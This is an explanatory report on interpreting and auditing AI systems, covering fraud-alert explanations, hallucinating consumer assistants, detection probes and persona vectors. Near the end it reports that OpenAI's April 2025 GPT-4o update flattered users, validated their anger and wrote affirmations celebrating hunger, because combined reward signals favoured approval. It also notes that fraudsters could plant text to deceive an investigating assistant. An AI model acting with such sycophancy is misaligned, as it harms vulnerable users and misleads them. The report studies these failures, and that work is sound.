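The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about chance. Adding explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but the difference from the score alone was not statistically significant.

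The sample was unrepresentative because the researchers had selected payments so that half were fraudulent, while the true share in the review band was about 15 per cent. Analysts who expect most payments to be legitimate will approve most of them, so in this sample they missed a lot of fraud. With the score, they caught only a quarter of it.

### The same analysts at a realistic fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using payments they hadn't seen. This time 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, and each condition had 500 payments instead of 200 or 300. The analysts could also escalate a case to a senior colleague, as in their normal work.

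The researchers added two placebo conditions. In one, the explanation listed factors chosen at random. In the other, it listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

They also used lost revenue instead of accuracy as the main result. They assumed that approving an honest $100 order is worth $400 to the retailer, because the customer is likely to come back. Refusing that order loses $80 on average, since many customers pay another way and stay. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts.

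lost revenue = cost of wrong decisions / revenue if every decision were right

Suppose two analysts review the same 20 orders of $100, three of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in $400 for each of the 17 honest orders, or $6,800 in total. The first analyst approves every order and loses $300 on each fraudulent one, for a total of $900, or 13.2 per cent of the $6,800. The second approves one fraudulent order and refuses two honest ones, losing $300 on the first mistake and $80 on each of the others, for a total of $460, or 6.8 per cent. Both analysts make three mistakes, so both are 85 per cent accurate.

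| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Lost revenue | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With random factors | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
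| With irrelevant factors | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

The score now improved accuracy instead of reducing it. It also saved 28 seconds per payment, but about 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer cases, because the times include an added ten minutes for each escalation.

Explanations slowed the analysts down and did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce lost revenue. Explanations that listed random factors did about as well as those that listed real ones. Yet the analysts felt more confident with real explanations, rating themselves certain in 36 per cent of cases with LIME, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone.

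The second study is better designed, so its result deserves more weight. But the two studies' findings on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They describe the first study's gain in accuracy from explanations as statistically significant, whereas Jesus and colleagues reported that it wasn't. The findings clearly conflict only on the effect of the score, which reduced accuracy in one study and improved it in the other.

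Both studies had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in much the same order, so practice could explain some of the differences in speed. The payments dated from 2019, and the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Nobody has shown that the results apply to scores from a transformer or to explanations written by an LLM.

The explanations gave the analysts more to read. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted factors compared with past decisions, and wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant details.

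### LLMs that write up alerts

LLMs can supply some of that context. They are too slow for most real-time scoring, but an analyst's review allows more time, and they could save analysts work. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27 per cent of financial crime teams' hours.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a deployed system that looks for money mules, people who pass on stolen money through their accounts. The system first showed analysts a chart of SHAP values, which they found slow to read. An LLM now turns the values into sentences, so an entry with a code-like name becomes "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". Analysts reported that they could decide sooner whether an alert deserved a closer look. *ChequeMark* (2026) also combines SHAP values with an LLM to explain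 alerts about suspicious business deposits. It uses an LLM instead of fixed templates because an LLM can adapt its wording to the type of fraud.

The analysts' reports are encouraging but weak evidence, since analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment also liked explanations that didn't improve their decisions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* also cites a finding that more than 90 per cent of non-experts considered such narratives convincing, which shows that the narratives are plausible but not that they are faithful.

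Some systems let the LLM investigate as well as write. In *FIA Framework*, Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that gathers evidence about a card-fraud alert and writes a report. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) notes that the assistant's evaluation covered 500 investigations and measured whether the assistant recovered the evidence and reasoned consistently. The evaluation didn't measure how long a decision took, what it cost, or whether a fraudster could deceive the assistant. The last omission is serious because a fraudster can choose some of the text in a payment record, such as the delivery instructions.

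### A comparison that a program can check

Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, give the LLM less freedom. Their system explains why one payment scored differently from similar ones, a question analysts often ask.

A fixed program first finds the ten most similar past payments whose scores differ from this one's by at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then compares SHAP values:

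contrast = SHAP value for this payment − average SHAP value for the ten others

Suppose the amount adds 4.5 to the suspicious payment's score and an average of 4.2 to the others'. The contrast is only 0.3, so the amount explains little of the difference in scores. If the customer's average spending over the past week adds 2.0 to the suspicious payment's score but subtracts 0.5 from the others', the contrast is 2.5, so average spending explains more of the difference.

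The program gives each piece of evidence an ID number. The LLM must cite these numbers when it writes the comparison, and a checking program verifies its claims against the record. If the text fails this check, the LLM can correct it once.

Dou and Cao ran both the system and the LLM alone three times on each of 300 payments. Both used GPT-5.6 and had the same files.

| | LLM alone | Full system |
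|---|---|---|
| Chose comparison payments | 43.2% | 100% |
| Chose payments with sufficiently different scores | 1.8% | 100% |
| Used SHAP values | 52.8% | 100% |
| Linked claims to numbered evidence | 0% | 100% |

The comparison favours the full system because the prompt for the LLM on its own left out the 0.2 threshold and the numbering, so its output could hardly have met those criteria except by luck. A fairer test would have included the rules in that prompt.

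One case does show a real difference. For a payment with a score of 0.93, the LLM alone chose comparison payments that also averaged 0.93 and named the amount as the main factor. That helps explain why the score was high, but the analyst had asked why it was different. The full system chose payments averaging 0.38. It found that the amount had raised their scores too, and that the customer's recent average spending accounted for most of the gap in scores.

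The checker can check whether the text agrees with the record, but not whether the payment was fraudulent or whether the explanation would help anyone decide. Dou and Cao used simulated payments and no analysts, so their system still needs a test like the one Amarasinghe and colleagues ran.

It also relies on a decision-tree model, for which a computer can calculate SHAP values quickly. A transformer such as Antom's takes 47 milliseconds a run, so the roughly 440 runs that AlMarri and colleagues needed for one loan application would take about 20 seconds. That is far too long to wait before approving a payment, but acceptable for an analyst or for answering a complaint the next day.

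### Reasons that help fraudsters

An analyst can read all of this in confidence. Telling the customer is riskier, because the customer may be the fraudster. In one case from Han and colleagues, someone whose payment failed tried another card on the same device. After another refusal, they changed both the card and the device, and the third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first.

That person apparently learned enough from two refusals that gave no reason. A message saying that the device had used too many cards would have saved them a step. Counterfactual explanations are especially awkward here because, although they can show a refused borrower what to change, a message such as "On a device you had used before, this payment would have gone through" would also show a thief how to avoid being refused.

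Withholding the reason for a refused payment can also harm customers. A customer who doesn't know that a new phone caused the refusal may have payments refused every day for a week. A bank could help without revealing much to fraudsters by asking the customer to confirm the payment in its app. It could also disclose factors that are hard to fake, such as the age of an account, and withhold those that a fraudster can change in seconds. It could give fuller reasons once it has confirmed who the customer is.

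EU payment law requires a bank that blocks a card to tell the customer why, unless giving the reasons would compromise security. Anti-money-laundering rules generally forbid a bank from telling customers that it has reported them.

### The exception in the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk list covers credit assessment but not fraud detection. According to the Act's preamble, credit assessment is included because a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, housing or electricity, and can perpetuate discrimination. For fraud detection, the preamble states only that systems provided for by EU law should not count as high-risk.

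There are good arguments for the exception. A refused payment usually does less harm than a refused mortgage, and the customer can often fix it with a phone call or another card. EU law requires payment companies to monitor transactions for fraud, and heavy duties on the tools would make that monitoring harder. Fraudsters also change tactics quickly, and a company may need to update its model before it could finish the required paperwork. If fraud detection were on the list, people harmed by its decisions could also demand an explanation under Article 86.

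But the need for secrecy doesn't justify the Act's whole exception. Along with the duty to explain, the exception removes the high-risk duties to test a model for bias, keep records and give regulators access, none of which would help fraudsters. The harm can also be serious. If a bank freezes an account because it suspects fraud, the owner may be unable to pay the rent. The GDPR could still give that person a right to an explanation if the decision was fully automated, but a single refused payment for shoes probably isn't serious enough to qualify.

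Credit scoring and fraud detection are also becoming harder to separate. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes a model from the financial company Revolut that learns from customers' banking records and is used for both. The Act classifies a system by its purpose, so the same learned features could face strict rules when used for credit scoring but not when used for fraud detection. A lender may also screen loan applications for fraud before assessing credit. An honest applicant who fails that check never reaches the credit model and may find it much harder to learn why they were rejected.

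## Assistants in phones, homes and shops

Mistakes by consumer assistants usually do less harm than a frozen bank account, and they are easier to document. A phone owner can compare a summary with the original article, and a camera owner knows who was at home, whereas a refused borrower can't tell whether a model judged the application correctly.

In December 2024, some iPhone users received an alert under the BBC's logo falsely saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Apple's software had written the alert as a summary of the BBC's own notifications. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained that month and that Apple promised in January 2025 to make the role of AI in the summaries clearer. After more criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for news and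 entertainment apps.

SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists two other false alerts, one that named the winner of the world darts championship before the competition had begun and one that wrongly reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Willison (2024) cites a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, which the feature summarized as "Netanyahu arrested". As Willison understands it, a model with about 3 billion parameters generated these summaries on the phone itself.

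The arrest warrant was in the text that the model had to shorten. The model's summary departed from that text, and more knowledge about the world would not have prevented the error.

### Events the cameras didn't record

Gemini for Home is Google's LLM-based assistant for speakers, smart displays and security cameras. Subscribers to its $20-a-month plan get written descriptions of what their cameras record and a daily summary. *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* (Whitwam, 2025) describes a trial in a house with three cameras and some dogs. The first daily summary reported a deer indoors, but the animal was one of the dogs. Several times, Gemini reported a person in rooms that held only dogs or were empty. It also reported that no package had arrived, although the system had tagged a clip as a delivery.

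Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025) collects reports from Reddit users. One user took out the trash himself, but his summary attributed it to "Michael", and nobody in the household has that name. Another user's summary called him "Sarah", though he is a man who lives alone. A third user reported a summary full of activity on a day when nobody had been home for 24 hours. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* reports that the AI identified an Australian user's cats as raccoons, which don't live wild in Australia, and kangaroos as people.

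Nobody has verified the reports about Michael and Sarah, and a handful of complaints can't show how common such errors are. Whitwam, who saw the system first-hand, found that it labelled most clips correctly.

Even a low error rate can make an alert useless, though. Suppose a household gets 50 alerts a day about people, and 1 per cent of them describe someone who isn't there. That is one false report every two days. If a burglar comes once in ten years, the owner will see about 1,800 false reports for each burglar. After a few false alarms, Whitwam expected to ignore even a correct report of a stranger in the house.

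Several faults that Google worked on in 2026 involved sound. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reports that a June update reduced accidental activations. In September, *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the assistant's conversation mode was responding to its own voice on some devices. One user's speaker picked up its own confirmation of a timer and set the same timer again. Google acknowledged the problem and began sending out a fix, but did not reveal the cause. *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) reports that in October Google also fixed devices that apologised for not understanding when nobody had spoken.

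### What set it off, and why it wrote that

An owner may want to know why an assistant responded as it did. A log can show which command or sensor caused the response, but not why the model produced those words.

The repeated timer is a good example of what a log can do. An invented log might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:02:10 | Microphone picks up "set a timer for ten minutes" |
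| 18:02:12 | Assistant sets timer 1 |
| 18:02:13 | Speaker starts playing "ten-minute timer, starting now" |
| 18:02:14 | Microphone picks up "ten-minute timer, starting now" |
| 18:02:15 | Assistant sets timer 2 |

The second command arrived while the speaker was playing the same words, so an engineer can find the fault without studying the model.

Camera alerts come from at least two systems. Google's *Gemini for Home* explains that software on the camera selects important frames and sends them to Google's servers with some data about the event. Gemini uses this material to write its descriptions. Either stage can go wrong. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* warns that a camera may mistake someone on a television for a person in the room, or count a person and their reflection as two people.

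Suppose an owner gets an alert about a person in an empty room. If the log shows that the first-stage detector tagged the clip "person", the detector made the mistake. If the tag was only "motion", the person first appeared in Gemini's description. To reduce clutter, Google has since stopped describing clips that show only motion, according to 9to5Google. The change may also prevent some invented details, because those clips often contain little to describe.

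A Google spokesperson told Whitwam that customers with the AI descriptions couldn't turn them off and get the basic notifications instead. The cheaper $10 plan still had the old labels.

A log can also record that Gemini wrote "Michael" and which frames it had received, but not why "Michael" got a higher score than "a man" or the user's real name. Both Reddit users asked the assistant why. It told the first that the camera "can identify faces even if you haven't explicitly named them". But recognising a face doesn't supply a name for it, and the user said he had never entered that one. It told the second that he had made two conflicting statements about Sarah, and asked him how both could be true.

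The model generates these replies later as new text, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it added 36 and 59. They may also be based on the mistake they are meant to explain. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* says owners can search events by their descriptions, so a follow-up question about Michael may just retrieve the description containing that name.

Google wasn't much more specific. It told Whitwam that an LLM "can sometimes make inferential mistakes", which applies to any wrong description.

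Google could learn more by running the Australian user's clip twice, with the location set first to Sydney and then to Ohio. If both descriptions mentioned a raccoon, the location had little influence on them. Whitwam did something similar by telling Gemini that the animals were dogs. Gemini then reported deer less often, though some later summaries mentioned a deer that was "probably" a dog. This shows that instructions affect the descriptions, but it doesn't show why the model originally wrote "deer".

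### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

Researchers have had more success explaining made-up answers to factual questions. Lindsey and colleagues, who used attribution graphs to trace the pre-eclampsia diagnosis, also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer. They found that "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for familiar names suppress them.

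Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays. The familiar name switched off the model's default of declining to answer, and it answered "basketball". When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the default stayed on and the model declined. They then artificially activated the features for familiar names, and the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

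A simplified formula shows how this can go wrong:

strength of "can't answer" = 3 − familiarity of the name (but never below 0)

If Michael Jordan has a familiarity of 5, "can't answer" is at 0 and the model answers. If Batkin has a familiarity of 0, "can't answer" stays at 3 and the model declines. The model can go wrong when a name has a familiarity of 3.5 because it appeared often in the training text, but seldom with the fact the user wants. "Can't answer" is again at 0, so the model gives the highest-scoring answer, even if it has little evidence for it.

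Something like this happened when the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suspect that such misfires cause many made-up answers, but they demonstrated the mechanism on only a few prompts.

Ferrando et al. (2024) had already found similar signals with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some directions in a model's activations indicated whether it recognised an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about names it recognised.

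The evidence doesn't show that the same mechanism produced "Michael". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mechanism suppresses a default refusal to answer a question, and a model that has to describe every clip may have no comparable default to suppress. The mechanism doesn't explain Apple's false headlines well either, because the model had the correct facts in its input.

### Flagging invented names as they appear

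If a model's activations differ when it is inventing something, a probe might detect this while the model is still writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe built to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details.

They first asked open-weight models for long answers with as many specifics as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and marked it as supported or not. This gave them about 25,000 labelled answers for training. The probe reads each token's activation near the end of the network, about 95 per cent of the way through the layers, and computes

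probability of invention = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, plus a constant. An s of −2 gives a probability of 0.12, and an s of 1.5 gives 0.82.

A name or date often consists of several tokens, and its score is the highest among them. If the three tokens in "Dr Elena Marsh" score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.82, the name scores 0.82. The average, 0.41, might hide the problem. The researchers chose the highest score because the error is often in one place, such as the last two digits of "born in 2002".

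The probe uses activations the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation, and an assistant could underline a doubtful name as it appears on the screen. The researchers compared the probe with semantic entropy, which generates several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. They also tested a stronger version of the probe that uses adapters, which are small trained additions to the model's layers.

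The table shows what share of the invented details in Llama-3.3-70B's text each method caught while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the genuine ones.

| Type of text | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, most of the probe's warnings can be false. Suppose a long answer contains 100 names and dates, ten of them invented. The probe with adapters would flag about seven of the invented ones and nine of the 90 genuine ones. If the model had invented only two, the probe would flag one or both of them and about ten genuine ones. As models invent less, a larger share of the warnings will be false unless the probe improves too.

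The labels also contain mistakes. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted known errors in text from Wikipedia, Claude found 81 per cent of them but rejected 16 per cent of the details they had left unchanged. Some of the probe's apparent false alarms may therefore be fabrications that Claude missed, and some of its apparent successes may be mistakes.

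Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop a model from answering. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 per cent and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. The researchers replaced an answer with "I don't know" whenever a token's score was too high, which made the remaining answers more accurate. But cutting invented answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider the method too unreliable for real products.

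A probe trained on one model worked nearly as well on text by another, with an AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A phone maker that buys access to a closed model could therefore run an open-weight model beside it and read the open-weight model's activations instead.

This result also suggests that a probe applied to another model's text responds partly to whether a name or date fits what the reading model has learned. It can't detect uncertainty in the model that wrote the text, because it never sees that model's activations. Text by larger models may contain correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, which would explain why the probes did worse on it. Probes on a small open-weight model are likely to have the same difficulty with text from today's leading assistants.

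Obeso and colleagues didn't design their probe for most of the errors in phones and homes at the start of this section. "Netanyahu arrested", for example, is a false claim about a real person. They also didn't design it for text that contradicts a source document. A much simpler check would be enough for "Michael", since a program could compare every name in a camera description with the names the owner has saved.

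### How often the leading models guess

Newer models can answer many more factual questions, but some of them still guess often when they can't. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate", which is in effect a guessing rate:

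guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and four partly right, and declines the other 16, its guessing rate is 20/40, or 50 per cent. The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean the model is wrong half the time.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave guessing rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The previous version of Astra, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50 per cent.

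The firm also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. The missing values, marked "about" in this table, are calculated from that score, assuming it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. This formula fits the firm's figures for the two Gemini models.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
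| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2 |

For every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives 21 more correct answers than Carbon and about seven more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less harm than about three correct answers do good. That may be true for questions about the plot of a film, but it is unlikely to be true when someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, because a person told "I don't know" would ask a pharmacist.

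A low guessing rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone, had a rate of 8 per cent. The rate can also change with a model's settings. Carbon's fell from 11 to 4 per cent when the testers lowered its effort setting from high to medium.

Guessing rates have fallen since the first version of the test a year earlier. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 81 per cent, so about half of all its responses were wrong. The comparison is rough because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

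These figures measure recall of facts, and an assistant that searches the web relies less on recall. Google began showing the sources of web answers on some smart displays in November (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*). Users can check an answer against its source, as iPhone owners could by opening the original news story. The test also doesn't cover descriptions of camera footage, where a model can fail by misreading a picture.

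### Rakuten's privacy filter

One large consumer service already uses probes. Rakuten, a Japanese company with an online shop and many other services, offers its customers AI agents. Customers' messages to these agents can contain names, home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, which Rakuten wanted to remove before passing the messages on. The interpretability company Goodfire helped build a filter to do this and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*.

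An email address is easy to recognise by its form, but a name often isn't. "Sakura" may be a customer or a cherry blossom, so the filter has to take the rest of the message into account. It does this in several steps:

1. A program cuts the message into pieces of up to 128 tokens.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, reads each piece. It runs beside the main model and doesn't write anything.
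3. An SAE rewrites each token's activation at layer 12 as strengths for 32,768 features.
4. A classifier uses these strengths to label the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of them.

The classifier is a random forest, the same type of model that scored payments in the second experiment with fraud analysts. Goodfire trained it only on artificial messages to avoid using customers' personal data. It therefore had to work on Japanese and English messages unlike those in its training data.

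Goodfire reports an F1 score of 96 per cent for the filter. When it instead asked Llama 3.1 8B directly to find the personal details, the score was 51 per cent. F1 combines missed details and false alarms into one number:

F1 = 2 × details correctly flagged / (all details flagged + all details present)

Suppose the messages contain 100 personal details. A filter that flags 104 items, 98 of them correctly, has an F1 score of 196/204, or 96 per cent. One that flags 96 items, 94 of them correctly, scores 188/196, which is also 96 per cent. The first filter misses two personal details and the second misses six. Rakuten cared most about missed details, so recall (the share of details found) matters more here than F1.

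The gap between 51 and 96 per cent suggests that the model's activations contain information that a simple question doesn't bring out. But the classifier was also trained on many labelled examples, while the prompted model was used off the shelf, so part of the gap may come from this training and not from looking inside the model.

The results support that reading. Goodfire also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same task in the conventional way, by adjusting its parameters. DeBERTa found as many details as the SAE filter when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too. A partial match means the method flagged at least half of a detail's tokens. Flagging six of an address's ten tokens would be a partial match, but the other four could still reveal the street.

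At comparable accuracy, the filter also cost about a tenth as much as having GPT-5 Mini check the messages and about a five-hundredth as much as using Claude Opus 4.1. Those models were current in 2025, and the ratios for newer ones will differ. *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a Goodfire sales page, puts the low end of the savings at 15-fold rather than tenfold.

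Goodfire accepts that conventional training is the better choice for some companies, but argues that probes are easy to add. Once Llama 3.1 8B is processing every message, adding a second probe, for example for credit card numbers, takes very little extra computation and leaves the first one unchanged. With DeBERTa, the company would have to retrain the model and check that it still detected names, or run a second model. This argument is reasonable for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but weak if the company needs only one filter.

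Goodfire sells the technology, and the published results come from the two companies that built the filter. Rakuten's decision to use the filter is some independent evidence that it works well enough, but doesn't show that it works better than DeBERTa would have.

### SAE probes and plain probes

A plain probe reads the activations directly, without an SAE. In Goodfire's tests, plain probes did worse than SAE probes, especially on Rakuten's real messages. This surprised the researchers, because most earlier work had found the opposite. Goodfire cites Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that SAE probes don't usually beat plain ones. It also cites 2025 studies by Smith and colleagues and by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which SAE probes did worse than plain ones on unfamiliar data. In 2024, though, Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs had an advantage in a task with little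 training data.

Probes on plain activations can be expected to predict better than probes on SAE features, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation and a probe given only its features can't recover it. The Barclays monitor of AI agents, for example, predicted better from plain activations.

Losing information can help, however, if the training data is misleading. Artificial messages may have quirks, such as names that always follow "My name is". A plain probe can learn to rely on these quirks and then fail on real messages. Broad features such as "a person's name" may be less tied to them.

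Goodfire suggests several other reasons for its result. The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than in earlier tests. Its SAE had only eight features for each number in the activation, compared with 32 in most earlier work, and larger SAEs tend to split one concept into many narrow features. The filter also labels single tokens, whereas two of the earlier studies classified whole prompts.

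The advantage of SAE probes may also depend on language. On data like the training data, they did better for Japanese and for Japanese and English combined, but not for English alone. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese, so the advantage might be smaller with a newer model that handles both languages well.

The main advantage of SAE probes should be that people can see which features the probes rely on. An engineer would have some reason to trust the filter if its most important feature responded to Japanese surnames, but if that feature responded to polite forms of address, the filter might miss names in casual messages. Goodfire writes that the features looked very interpretable in its first checks, but it did not publish those results.

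The filter reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, not those of the model that answers the customer, so even a fully interpretable filter would explain only why it removed a word. If Rakuten's agent recommends a charger that doesn't fit the customer's phone, the filter's features can't show why it did so.

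## Chatbots: a flattering update and audits before release

A chatbot's flattery is harder to catch than a security camera's mention of a Michael who doesn't live in the house, because people enjoy flattery and it may contain no false statements. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable.

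OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version of ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

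The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Two harmless changes and a harmful sum

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data.

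Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and training rates each reply by this formula:

reward = quality weight × quality + approval weight × user approval

A candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

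| Change to training | Quality weight | Approval weight | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Quality counts for less | 0.7 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Approval added | 1 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but both together make training favour flattery.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, though the company worded it cautiously. A firmer test would be to repeat the training without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappears. This would be an ablation of the training process rather than the model, and OpenAI doesn't report one in its account.

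### Why the tests passed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model by hand, and offered it to a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The users who tried the model seemed to like it.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well in the trial.

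Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

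OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

None of these remedies involves looking inside the model. Testers might have caught much of the problem by showing the model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing its responses. But they would have had to decide to test for flattery, and OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while without making it part of the release checks.

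### A vector for flattery

Later in 2025, *Persona vectors*, a study by Chen, Arditi and colleagues from Anthropic's research programme, described a way to measure such traits from a model's activations. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. An LLM turns the description into instructions that bring the trait out and instructions that suppress it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both sets of instructions.

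*Steering at the Source* (2026) publishes instructions of this kind. For sycophancy, one set begins "You are a Sycophancy assistant" and the other "You are a helpful assistant". The persona vector is the average activation for answers under the first set minus the average for answers under the second. Tripathy and Buckmann took the same kind of difference between applicants' names.

In the toy model, suppose the activations for flattering answers average (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and those for other answers average (0.3, 0.4, 0.4). The difference, (0.6, −0.2, 0), is the persona vector, and researchers can use it like a probe's weights to measure the trait in a new answer. The flattering average scores 0.50 and the other average scores 0.10. A new answer with activation (0.7, 0.3, 0.1) scores 0.36, which is closer to the flattering average.

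A developer could take this reading at each turn and investigate a conversation where it rises from 0.12 to 0.36. The vector can also screen training data. If the reply in a training example has a reading of 0.45 and the model's own reply to the same prompt has a reading of 0.15, training on that example will probably push the model towards flattery. OpenAI could in principle have used this method to compare the replies that earned a thumbs-up with those that didn't, but it came out after the update.

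To steer the model, the researcher subtracts some of the vector. Subtracting half of it from (0.7, 0.3, 0.1) gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and lowers the reading from 0.36 to 0.16.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried this on two small open-weight models with vectors for sycophancy, evil and a tendency to make things up. When further training changed one of these traits, the activations had usually moved along the matching vector, and the researchers could use the vectors to identify training data likely to cause such a change. Subtracting a vector while the models were answering reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered their scores on a general knowledge test.

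Adding the unwanted vector during training did less damage. If the vector already supplies the flattery, training is less likely to build it into the parameters. The developer then removes the vector before release.

Researchers who steer a model also have to check that its text still makes sense. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) scores steered text for evil and for coherence, each from 0 to 100. One model, steered towards evil, had to continue a sentence about someone who discovers a flaw in a system. It wrote about a man who longs to use the flaw to wreak havoc on the world, and the text scored about 90 for evil and 88 for coherence. Steering reliably produced the evil persona, but coherence varied between samples.

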